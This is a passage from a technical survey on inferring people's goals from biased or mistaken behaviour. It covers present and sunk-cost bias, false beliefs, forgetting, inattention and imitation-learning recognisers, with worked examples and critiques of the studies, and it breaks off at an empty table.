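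- *Present bias, b (at least 1)* multiplies the cost of the next step only. A path whose steps cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ seems to cost b · c₁ + c₂ + c₃.
- *Sunk-cost bias, λ (at least 0)* makes giving up feel like a loss. After spending K, the actor feels a loss of λ · K if she stops.

She continues as long as

R − perceived cost of the remaining path ≥ −λ · K.

An actor with b = 1 and λ = 0 is unbiased. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) uses an equivalent form of present bias that shrinks future costs instead of enlarging the present one.

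An example with three nodes shows both biases. A gym membership costs 4, taking a yoga class then takes effort equivalent to 10, and completing the class is worth 19. An unbiased actor would gain 19 − 14 = 5. With b = 2, the total seems to be 2 × 4 + 10 = 18 at the start, which is less than 19, so the actor buys the membership. When it is time for the class, the effort seems equivalent to 20, which is more than 19. If λ = 0, she stays at home. If λ = 1/2, staying at home feels like a loss of 2 and going feels like a loss of 1, so her attachment to the past cost outweighs her impatience and she goes.

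The paper's full example adds a basic membership that costs 1, plus 2 for each class. The membership described above becomes the deluxe one, with all classes free. For a single class, the basic membership is cheaper, at 13 in total. The outcomes below use b = 2, and λ = 1/2 for actors with both biases.

| Actor | Buys | Takes the class |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Basic | Yes |
| Naive, present bias only | Basic | No |
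| Naive, both biases | Basic | No |
| Sophisticated, present bias only | Nothing | No |
| Sophisticated, both biases | Deluxe | Yes |

The last actor deliberately pays more, because she knows that she would hate to waste the money. A recogniser that assumes she is unbiased would misinterpret her choice. Suppose the candidate goals are taking one class and taking two. The deluxe membership costs 1 more than the basic one for one class and 1 less for two, so at β = 1 the standard formula gives two classes a posterior of 0.73. But if people who want one class also buy the deluxe membership to commit themselves, the purchase is little or no evidence that she wants two.

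Without present bias, sunk costs make no difference in this model, because an actor who starts on a worthwhile plan never has a reason to stop. When outcomes are uncertain, sunk costs matter even without present bias. Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* with a slot machine that pays 10 with probability 1/3 each round and costs 3 for the first round and 4 for the second. An unbiased actor plays once and stops. A naive actor with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels a loss of 1 if she quits and expects to lose only 0.67 by playing on, so she plays again.

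This affects what the recogniser can infer from persistence when it does not know how much the prize is worth to the actor. If she is unbiased, playing the second round shows that she values the prize at 12 or more. If she is naive with λ = 1/3, it shows only that she values the prize at 9 or more, which the recogniser already knew from the first round.

### From the graph model to a posterior over goals

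*Planning with Multiple Biases* studies how much biased actors lose, not how to infer their goals, but a recogniser could use its model as follows.

1. For each candidate goal, set the reward and compute the cheapest remaining cost from every state.
2. At each observed state, work out the perceived payoff of every next step and of giving up.
3. Turn these payoffs into probabilities. The actor in the paper always takes the best-looking option, so the recogniser has to add noise, for example with the Boltzmann rule.
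4. Multiply the probabilities along the path, and average over plausible values of b and λ.

The main addition is that the planner can give up, since the standard method considers only plans that reach the goal. Suppose someone buys the membership for 4 and then does not attend yoga. She may have wanted the class or only the members' discount at the gym's shop, and the two were equally likely when she paid. Someone who wanted only the discount never attends. With β = 1, the three-node case gives these results.

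| Planner model | Probability of staying away if she wanted the class | Posterior that she wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| b = 2, λ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| b = 2, λ = 1/2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In the last model, the posterior also depends on the price she paid. If the membership had cost 2, quitting would have felt less wasteful and the posterior would be 0.33. The standard method gives the same posterior whatever the price, because past costs cancel.

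The computation is fast for naive actors because step 1 does not depend on b or λ. It is harder for sophisticated actors, whose next action depends on how much they will have spent by each later point. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that finding a sophisticated actor's path is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. When costs are small whole numbers, the path can be found efficiently using a table of every state and every possible amount spent. This would be practical for a gym but not for domains with very many states.

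No one appears to have tested this model in goal recognition. The closest work is *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which altered environments to make actors reveal their goals sooner. One of its simulations used a hyperbolic discounter with k = 8, for whom a single step of delay cuts a reward to a ninth of its value. On 6-by-6 grids with two goals, the method shortened the stretch in which the actor behaves the same way for both goals, and shortened it more than greedy search did. But the method was given the actor's bias in advance, and Kasumba and colleagues did not compare a recogniser that modelled the discounting with one that ignored it. Their simulated actors also had no sunk-cost bias. A direct test on people would need to record where they meant to go before they set out, since where they end up does not show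 whether they changed their minds on the way.

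## Modelling false beliefs, forgetting and limited attention

People can plan sensibly and still puzzle a better-informed observer if they have a false belief, or have forgotten or failed to notice something. A walker may be patient and plan many steps ahead, yet head for a grocery entrance that closed last week because she thinks it is still open. Someone may have forgotten where they left their phone, and a driver may not have noticed a patch of ice. A recogniser can account for such behaviour if its planner model uses the actor's beliefs instead of the world's actual state.

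### Planning from what the actor believes

An unbiased planner model gives the probability of an action in the real state of the world, P(a | s, g). If the actor may be mistaken about that state, the probability depends on her belief b, and the recogniser has to sum over the beliefs she might have held along the way:

P(O | g) = Σ P(b₀) · Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) · P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ).

The sum runs over all belief histories b₀, b₁, … and the product over the steps t. P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the planner model applied to the believed state, and P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ) describes how the belief changes when the actor reaches state sₜ. If the actor always knows the truth, only one belief history is possible and the formula reduces to the ordinary likelihood. The formula assumes that the recogniser sees every action and state. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a related formula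 for a recogniser that is unsure of the real state.

An actor can also be wrong about what her actions do, such as how far a car slides when she brakes. Planning researchers call these rules the dynamics, and write them as T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The recogniser replaces T with the believed dynamics T̃, works out how someone with goal g would plan under them, and multiplies the action probabilities:

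P(O | g, T̃) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, g, T̃).

Suppose the grocery has a north door and a south door, and a pharmacy stands beside the north door, which closed last week. The walker is equally likely to want either shop, and there is an even chance that she hasn't heard about the closure. She goes the way that suits her goal and beliefs 95% of the time. She walks north, reaches the closed door and turns back.

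| Observed so far | Posterior for the grocery if she must know about the closure | Posterior if she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Walks north | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Sees the closed door and turns back | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A recogniser that assumes she knew has to treat the walk as a slip whichever shop she wants, so it cannot tell which one she wants. The other recogniser can explain the walk without a slip, because it models her belief as changing when she sees the door. As soon as she sets off north, it also assigns a probability of 0.33 to her wanting groceries and thinking the north door is open, which may be reason enough for an assistant to mention the closure.

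Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, distinguished ill-formed plans from incoherent ones. If Alice sets off for a party with a cake but has the wrong address, her plan is *ill-formed*, meaning that it would work only if her false beliefs were true. A plan is *incoherent* if it wouldn't achieve the supposed goal even if the actor's beliefs were true, as when Alice buys the cake and throws it away. An assistant can help with an ill-formed plan by correcting the address. If the plan looks incoherent, the assistant may well be wrong about what Alice believes, and Shvo and colleagues suggest that it ask her.

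### Fitting the actor's own physics

The ways someone might misjudge how a machine moves are harder to list than the possible beliefs about a door. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers people's beliefs about dynamics from their behaviour in tasks with known rewards. This reverses the usual problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer the rewards.

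1. Record a person's actions on several tasks whose goals are known.
2. Assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational according to their own beliefs. The value of an action is then Q(s, a) = the average, over the outcomes that T̃ predicts, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Search for the T̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty whenever the values and T̃ violate the equation in step 2.
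4. On a new task, use T̃ to work out what the person expected each action to do.

Ordinary methods for learning dynamics fit a model to what happened after each action, which would recover the real physics. This method instead needs the outcome the person expected, which may never have occurred.

The main difficulty is that many beliefs can explain the same actions. If all the recordings come from one task, a T̃ in which every action leads straight to the target explains them perfectly. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also tried restricting T̃ to outcomes that some action could produce, which amounts to assuming that a mistaken person confuses one action with another.

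In the first simulation, an actor moved around a 7-by-7 grid with its controls scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move it down. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method learned the actor's beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. It also did better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied by location. In the second simulation, an actor steered a sliding object as though it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred that the actor thought the keys controlled velocity, when they controlled acceleration.

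In a third simulation, which is closer to goal recognition, the scrambled actor pursued unknown rewards. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover these rewards under the assumption that the actor knew the real controls, but it recovered them accurately when it used the actor's beliefs, learned from the earlier tasks.

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places. Each person played 45 episodes alone and 45 with an assistant, in an order that varied between people. The method chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant used this slower physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would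 take it there in the real game.

| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I didn't crash" (1 to 7) | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 6.00 |

People landed successfully more often with help (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). With 12 people and two conditions, these statistics mean that the average improvement on each measure was about three times the standard deviation of the improvements, a very large effect that chance does not plausibly explain.

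It is less clear what this shows about people's beliefs. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but lack the capacity to plan with them. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone, and the study did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the craft down. However, people who almost always crashed still leaned towards agreeing that they understood the physics, which fits a false belief better than slow reactions.

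The players seem to have shared the same error. Because some people played with help first, the assistant modelled each new player from earlier players' unassisted games. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each player's own games, they got the same result. A recogniser might therefore be able to correct for such an error without any data on the person it is observing. However, the assistant inferred only where the player wanted the craft to be a moment later, and didn't have to identify the player's goal from a list.

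A false belief matters to a recogniser only if it changes what the actor does. When Hong and colleagues simulated actors who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, the error in the inferred reward followed the change in behaviour more closely than the size of the false belief. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give a worst-case limit on the damage. If d is the largest difference between T and T̃ (0 for identical predictions, 2 for completely different ones), γ is the discount factor and R is the largest reward, then ignoring the false belief costs the learned behaviour at most

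d · γ · R / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this comes to 90d. The total discounted rewards of any two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20, so the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.22. For a walker who is certain that a closed door is open, d is 2 and the limit is 180. The formula is useful for seeing that the possible damage grows quickly as γ approaches 1, but not for estimating the damage from beliefs that are plainly wrong.

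### Forgetting

In the models so far, the actor's mistake either stays fixed or disappears when she sees the truth. An actor who forgets can also lose a correct belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) models this with a memory that decays.

Their actor starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and so does each end of the crossbar at the top. The actor earns a reward for reaching the end whose object matches the one in the room, and the reward shrinks with time. The actor can see only the cells around it, so it has to look in the room and then remember what was there.

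At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of turning into a blank. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 13% chance of surviving four steps. If the actor also saw the object on the three steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one sighting survives rises to 26%.

The actor works out its belief by applying Bayes' rule to everything it still remembers. It can't simply update its previous belief, because losing an old memory changes what the rest of its history implies. It then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, using a policy trained for its own value of θ. Different values produce recognisably different behaviour:

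- With perfect memory, the actor looks once and goes straight to the matching end.
- At θ = 0.4, it stays to look several times.
- At θ = 0.7, it sometimes sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- At θ = 1, it skips the room and guesses.

This actor is sophisticated, in the sense used earlier for impatience, because its policy accounts for its own forgetfulness. Many people overestimate their memory, and a naive forgetter would look once, set off confidently and turn the wrong way. To cover that case, the model would need a second parameter, for the memory the actor thinks it has.

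To infer θ, the recogniser must also infer what the actor currently remembers, and the number of possible memories grows rapidly with time. Zhu and colleagues used a nested particle filter, which keeps a separate set of simulated memories for each candidate value of θ.

1. When the actor makes a new observation, add it to every simulated memory and apply one round of forgetting, at the rate that memory belongs to.
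2. Compute the belief that each memory implies, and the probability that an actor with that belief would take the action actually observed.
3. Multiply the weight of each memory by this probability.
4. Multiply the weight of each θ by the average of these probabilities over its memories.

The recogniser is given the maze, the reward, the form of the memory decay and everything the actor has seen. From the actor's behaviour, it infers θ and the contents of the actor's memory. In simulations with θ between 0 and 1, the average error in θ was 0.0087 after 100 steps. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, since actors with similar memories often behave alike.

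These conditions are favourable because the true value was always one of 11 evenly spaced values, the recogniser's prior covered the same 11, and the simulated actors forgot exactly as the recogniser assumed. An error of 0.0087 therefore mostly means the filter picked the right value out of 11. A person's memory also depends on factors the model omits, such as how memorable the object was, and Zhu and colleagues say their decay rule is probably too simple for realistic actors.

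They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could do nothing, remind the actor of an earlier observation, or, for a larger penalty, suggest the next action. It learned to leave actors with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone. For θ between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave both reminders and suggestions, usually near the end of a trip, when the actor had to choose which way to turn. For θ of 0.9 and above, it relied on suggestions, because the actor would forget a reminder almost at once.

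A person might help in this way, but the simulated actors were easy to help because they always believed reminders and followed suggestions whenever they were uncertain enough. Zhu and colleagues report what help the assistant chose, but not how much more often the actors reached the right outcome because of it.

### Limited attention

An actor may also leave something out of her plan because she never noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled a driver who plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. They call this subset a construal, C. *Attention-aware inverse planning* means estimating from a person's actions which kinds of object she tends to notice or ignore.

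At the start of each episode, the driver picks a construal with probability

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ · nᵢ(C)).

V(s, C) is how well she would really do if she planned with only the objects in C. |C|, the number of those objects, represents mental effort. nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is her bias towards that type. She is more likely to notice objects of type i if λᵢ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

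Suppose that she would lose an average of 2 points by overlooking one patch of ice and 20 by overlooking a second, beside some parked cars. With no bias, she notices the first patch with probability 0.73 and the second almost always. With λ = −10 for ice, she nearly always overlooks the first patch but still notices the second. With λ = −100, she overlooks both. Banerjee and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where a driver with a moderate bias crosses one icy patch and avoids the next, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both.

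In the model, the driver's choice of what to ignore depends on the consequences of ignoring it. This is odd, because she could hardly know the consequences without having noticed the thing itself. She might have a rough idea of the danger from experience, but a driver about to make her worst mistakes probably lacks even that.

The recogniser doesn't know which construal the driver picked, so it sums over all of them:

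P(O | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁) · Π P(aₜ | sₜ, C), over all construals C.

It then searches for the values of λ that make the observed driving most probable. It keeps the reward function, the destination, the real dynamics and the list of possible biases fixed, and infers only the strengths of the biases. Standard inverse reinforcement learning instead infers unknown rewards, assuming that the driver sees everything.

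Banerjee and colleagues tested whether unusual rewards could explain behaviour caused by inattention. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a fully attentive driver to them. They let the model include a bonus for driving on ice, which could be larger or smaller between traffic cones, and also fitted its noise and discount rate. Even the best-fitting driver was much more erratic than the inattentive one and sometimes missed the destination. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed mainly the first. A separate bonus for every cell on the map might have matched this scene better, but those bonuses would not have applied to any other road.

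A larger grid-world test used 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases, and the method received 125 drives by each, spread over 25 scenes. It estimated the biases about cones and ice well, but the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers noticed any car in their way whatever their bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving. As with an unknown planning depth, this is a minor problem if the recogniser only has to infer the driver's goal.

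For the other experiment, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which the main vehicle had to merge, give way or change lanes. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded human paths, while a trained driving policy controlled the main vehicle. The policy could observe only one other vehicle at a time, chosen according to three biases about the direction and movement of traffic. In one scene, the main vehicle overtook the vehicle ahead when the policy observed that vehicle, but crashed when the policy observed only a vehicle behind.

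The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 such simulated drivers from 80 nine-second drives each, or 12 minutes per driver. Shorter records gave worse estimates. Inference took about three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of simulation on a larger computer to measure how well each construal worked.

This result shows that the method can cope with the complexity of real traffic. It does not show how well the method works on human actions, because every driver whose biases the method estimated was a trained agent placed in a scene from the Waymo dataset. These agents also kept the same construal for all nine seconds of driving, whereas a person shifts attention in that time. Banerjee and colleagues list changing construals and tests on human behaviour as future work.

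### Inferring the goal as well

A goal recogniser cannot assume the one thing that these three methods mostly take as given.

| Study | Known in advance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards of the training tasks, real dynamics | Believed dynamics, then the outcome the person intends next |
| Zhu and colleagues | Goal, maze, form of forgetting, what the actor has seen | Rate of forgetting, contents of memory |
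| Banerjee and colleagues | Reward and destination, dynamics, types of bias | Strength of each bias |

The extension is simple in principle, since the recogniser runs the same calculation for every candidate goal and compares the totals. For the forgetful actor, this would mean training a policy for each combination of goal and forgetting rate, or 220 policies for 20 goals and 11 rates. The harder problem is that a false belief and a different goal can lead to the same actions, in which case more computation cannot distinguish them.

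*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already posed the problem of jointly inferring an actor's rewards, her beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics. But according to Reddy and colleagues, its algorithm required the beliefs to match reality. They adapted it to infer rewards and false beliefs together, and it did better than chance but much worse than a two-stage approach that first learns the beliefs from tasks with known goals. The two-stage approach seems the safest where such tasks are available, as when someone practises with a new wheelchair.

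Without them, it helps to observe situations where the false belief makes no difference. Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but doesn't realise she can cut through certain unlocked buildings. Suppose she visits three neighbourhoods. In the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. In the other two, she could reach it only by cutting through a building, and she goes to the restaurant.

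If she picks the best option she knows of 95% of the time, a recogniser that assumes she knows about the shortcuts gives the bakery a probability of only 0.05 of being her favourite. A recogniser that treats her knowing and not knowing about them as equally likely gives 0.90, but it would give 0.33 if it used only the last two neighbourhoods. The first trip raises the probability because her ignorance of the shortcuts couldn't have affected it.

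Rane and colleagues tested a version of this on three simulated maps. In the hard case, their model that inferred both preference and knowledge was correct, while the model that inferred only preference gave high probability to the wrong answer. They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% judged Alice's preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the first model and 0.76 with the second, but each correlation is based on only four cases. This part of the study tested people only as observers, because the paths came from simulated actors, and it included only two possible goals and two possible states of knowledge.

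A recogniser can consider more candidate beliefs if it keeps track of what each actor could have seen. Farrell and Ware (2020) did this with story-generation software in *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*. The characters walk between rooms, trade objects and sometimes lie, and they learn about a room only by entering it. Each candidate explanation is a set of goals and a set of false beliefs. The recogniser keeps the candidates that explain the most observed actions and doesn't favour short plans.

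Farrell and Ware tested the method on 855 simulated sequences, some with actions missing, and gave it ten candidates for each. It ruled out all but the true candidate in 242 cases (28%) and ruled out none in 22. When the full sequence was visible, about two candidates remained on average. The true candidate always remained, because it had generated the sequence. They also used 33 sequences from people playing a police training simulation. Nobody knew what those players had really believed or wanted, so they compared the method's results with the opinions of trained raters, which again measures agreement with observers.

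When several explanations remain, the choice between them depends on the prior. In the grocery example, the grocery's posterior was 0.34 after the walker went north, assuming an even chance that she hadn't heard about the closure. It would be 0.13 if that chance were 10% and 0.48 if it were 90%. After she turns back at the door, the posterior is 0.74 with a 10% chance and 0.95 with a 90% chance, so the prior still matters but no longer changes which shop is more likely.

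Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this prior explicit. Their method estimates an expert's rewards and believed dynamics together, and its prior sets how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. In simulated robot tasks, their algorithms outperformed earlier methods, and the learned behaviour was most robust when the prior assumed very accurate beliefs. That assumption is a sensible starting point for experts, but the prior should leave more room for error when someone is new to a building or a machine.

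People's opinions are another source of evidence. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, had people rate a robot's behaviour, and inferred from the ratings both what they wanted from the robot and what they wrongly believed it could do. In a user study where the robot's appearance gave people a false impression, the method recovered their true preferences. People can rate behaviour they would never have chosen, so ratings can reveal things that their own actions don't, but collecting ratings requires interrupting them.

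## Learning how people plan from examples of their behaviour

The forgetful walker and the inattentive driver each needed a separate planner model, and someone had to identify each bias before a recogniser could allow for it. People probably have more quirks than anyone will list. Given recordings of people pursuing known goals, a recogniser can learn what they usually do on the way to each goal without a theory of why they do it. For example, recordings of the walker's trips to the grocery would reveal her habit of going through the park.

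This approach, called imitation learning, trains a policy on demonstrations by people whose goals are known. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

### One policy per goal

GRAIL, short for Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning, trains a separate policy for each candidate goal. Elhadad and colleagues presented it at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, with three training methods:

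- *Behavioural cloning* learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It works from the demonstrations alone and needs no simulator.
- *Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)* trains two networks against each other. One acts in a simulator, and the other learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The first network improves by becoming harder to distinguish.
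- *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL)* works similarly but also learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. GRAIL uses only the policy that comes with it.

To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares each observed action aₜ with the action that the policy for goal g predicts in the same state, and averages the squared differences over T steps:

score(g) = −(1/T) · Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

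The goal with the highest score wins. This requires no planning at recognition time, so it is fast.

In the walker's case, suppose each action is a vector with a 1 for the direction taken and a 0 for the other. The grocery policy gives an eastward start a probability of 0.1, so its squared difference from the observed action is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The work policy gives it 0.5, for a smaller squared difference of 0.5, so GRAIL ranks work first. Bayes' rule gives the same ranking when the priors are equal. But if she goes to the grocery ten times as often as to work, the grocery's posterior is 0.67, while GRAIL still ranks work first because its score doesn't include priors.

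Using squared differences instead of likelihoods also changes the effect of rare actions. In this coding, a single step can add no more than 2 to a goal's squared difference, so one action that never appeared in the demonstrations cannot rule the goal out. The drawback is that an action with a probability of 1 in 100 adds 1.96 and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 2.00, although the first is a hundred times as likely. Elhadad and colleagues list calibrated probabilities as future work, and an assistant would need them to decide whether to step in or wait.

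### How well GRAIL did

The main tests used a 9-by-9 grid, with ten simulated routes to each goal. GRAIL was trained on seven of them and tested on the other three. It was compared mainly with GRAQL, a recogniser that uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to estimate the value of every action for each goal. GRAQL then compares the observed actions with those that have high values for each goal.

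In the first test, the actor had a habit like the walker's. It always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other, although other routes were equally short. With the first 20% to 40% of the route visible, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1-score of 1.0, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The F1-score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

The habit alone does not seem to explain a gap this large. No shortest route to the southern goal starts north, so an exact planner that doesn't model the habit would still identify the goal of every northbound walk. Only the eastbound walks would be ambiguous, and breaking those ties at random would give an overall accuracy of 75% and an F1-score of about 0.73. GRAQL's lower score is probably related to its learned values, since in training it mostly explored routes that started east.

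In the second test, the actor made pointless half-turns before each action without changing its route. The third used efficient routes.

| Actor | Goals | Observability | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
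| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

*Average F1-scores over ten runs.*

With suboptimal actors, behavioural cloning beat GRAQL in seven of the nine combinations of goals and observability, tied in one and lost in one. With optimal actors, it lost in all nine. The individual differences are uncertain. For example, with six goals and 10% observability, the 95% confidence intervals that Elhadad and colleagues give in the full version of the paper are 0.23 to 0.51 for cloning and 0.39 to 0.63 for GRAQL. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing. Cloning's losses also make sense, because a cloned policy was trained only on the squares along seven routes, whereas GRAQL tried about 200,000 actions all over the grid. The two adversarial methods also train in a simulator,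 and with six goals they beat GRAQL even when the actors were optimal.

The half-turns are an odd test of suboptimal behaviour because they waste the same effort whatever the goal. Masters and Sardina called this kind of waste uniform. A cost-based recogniser would largely cancel it out, but the comparison did not include one. GRAQL has trouble with the half-turns because it compares actions step by step, and an efficient actor would never make them.

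A further test used a simulated robot arm with four possible targets and only the first 2% of each movement visible. Behavioural cloning did best at every level of noise, beating DRACO, a recogniser built on deep reinforcement learning, by up to about 0.4. The noise was random, so the test covered slips but not bias. All versions of GRAIL also beat DRACO when there was no noise. One possible reason is that GRAIL learned the quirks of the algorithm that generated the arm's movements, while DRACO had trained with a different algorithm.

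In all of these tests, the researchers made up the biases, and GRAIL trained on the kind of behaviour it then had to recognise, while the baselines learned from rewards and saw no demonstrations. The results show that examples of an actor's behaviour are valuable, but not that imitation is the best way to use them. A planner-based recogniser could have used the same seven routes to estimate how often the actor goes through the park.

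### Learning the planner itself

GRAIL learns each goal separately, so nothing it learns from a person's trips to the grocery store helps it recognise their trips to the pharmacy. Someone who is easily tempted on one errand will probably be tempted on others, and a recogniser should be able to use that. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases that carry over from one goal to another.

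One method treats a person's planning as a function that takes a grid map and a set of rewards and returns a choice of action for every square. A neural network learns this function from examples. To infer unknown rewards, the method holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the observed ones.

Behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they plan, so the method needs extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two others:

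- *Some rewards are known.* The network learns the person's planning from tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to copy a simulated optimal planner. The method then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that gave or took away reward. Actors sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. Six kinds of actor were simulated, each with and without Boltzmann noise: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, a planner that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. The score was the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

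| Actor | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

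On average, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Much of this gain came from not having to know in advance whether the actor was noisy. For actors without noise, the learned planners did about as well as a network that assumed optimality. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy discounters, and only when some rewards were known. Without known rewards, the learned planner did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption on naive noisy discounters.

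Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was "dwarfed" by the loss in performance from using a neural network as a planner. With an optimal actor, an exact planner scored 98.1, about ten points more than either learned planner. The exact planner did far worse with the noisy discounter, which makes their conclusion look a little too pessimistic, but that planner assumed no noise. An exact planner that assumed a sensible amount of noise would have been the strongest rival, and they did not test one.

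Another of their results shows that a planner model can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they want, so accurate predictions are not enough to validate it. When no rewards were known and the network did not start as a copy of an optimal planner, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, with a score of 2.6. Yet this version was the best at predicting optimal actors' moves on new maps, with 72% correct against 64% for the version that started as a copy.

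The method also needed 8,000 demonstrations per experiment, each giving the actor's choice in every square of a map, which is far more data than anyone could collect from one person. Shah and colleagues hoped that better neural planners would make the idea practical. More recent work has avoided the planner altogether. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour with known rewards. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. But the network depends on new people behaving like the people in its training data, and GRAIL has the same limitation.

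### Learning one person's traits from past walks

Differences between people cause problems for any method that pools their demonstrations. Suppose one walker starts nine in ten grocery trips north and another starts nine in ten east. A policy trained equally on both gives each direction a probability of one half, as an unbiased planner model does. The policy captures neither habit, though each is easy to see in that walker's own record.

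One solution is to train a network on many people's behaviour, then give it a new person's record to use when interpreting what they are doing now. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated pedestrians. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others.) The map had 24 destinations, such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each pedestrian had stable preferences among them and might falsely believe that up to five were closed.

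The network works in three steps:

1. From ten of the walker's past walks, it estimates her preferences.
2. From those and her five most recent walks, it estimates which places she thinks are open. If she has stopped going to a favourite café, she may believe it has closed.
3. It combines both estimates with the part of the current walk seen so far, and predicts the destination.

Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated walkers, along with the walkers' true preferences, beliefs and destinations. They tested it mainly on new walks by the same walkers and by 15 others. They compared it with a hand-written Bayesian planner, which based its priors on how often the walker had visited each place and assumed that she would take a nearly shortest path.

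| Share of the walk visible | Same walkers: network | Same walkers: written planner | New walkers: network | New walkers: written planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
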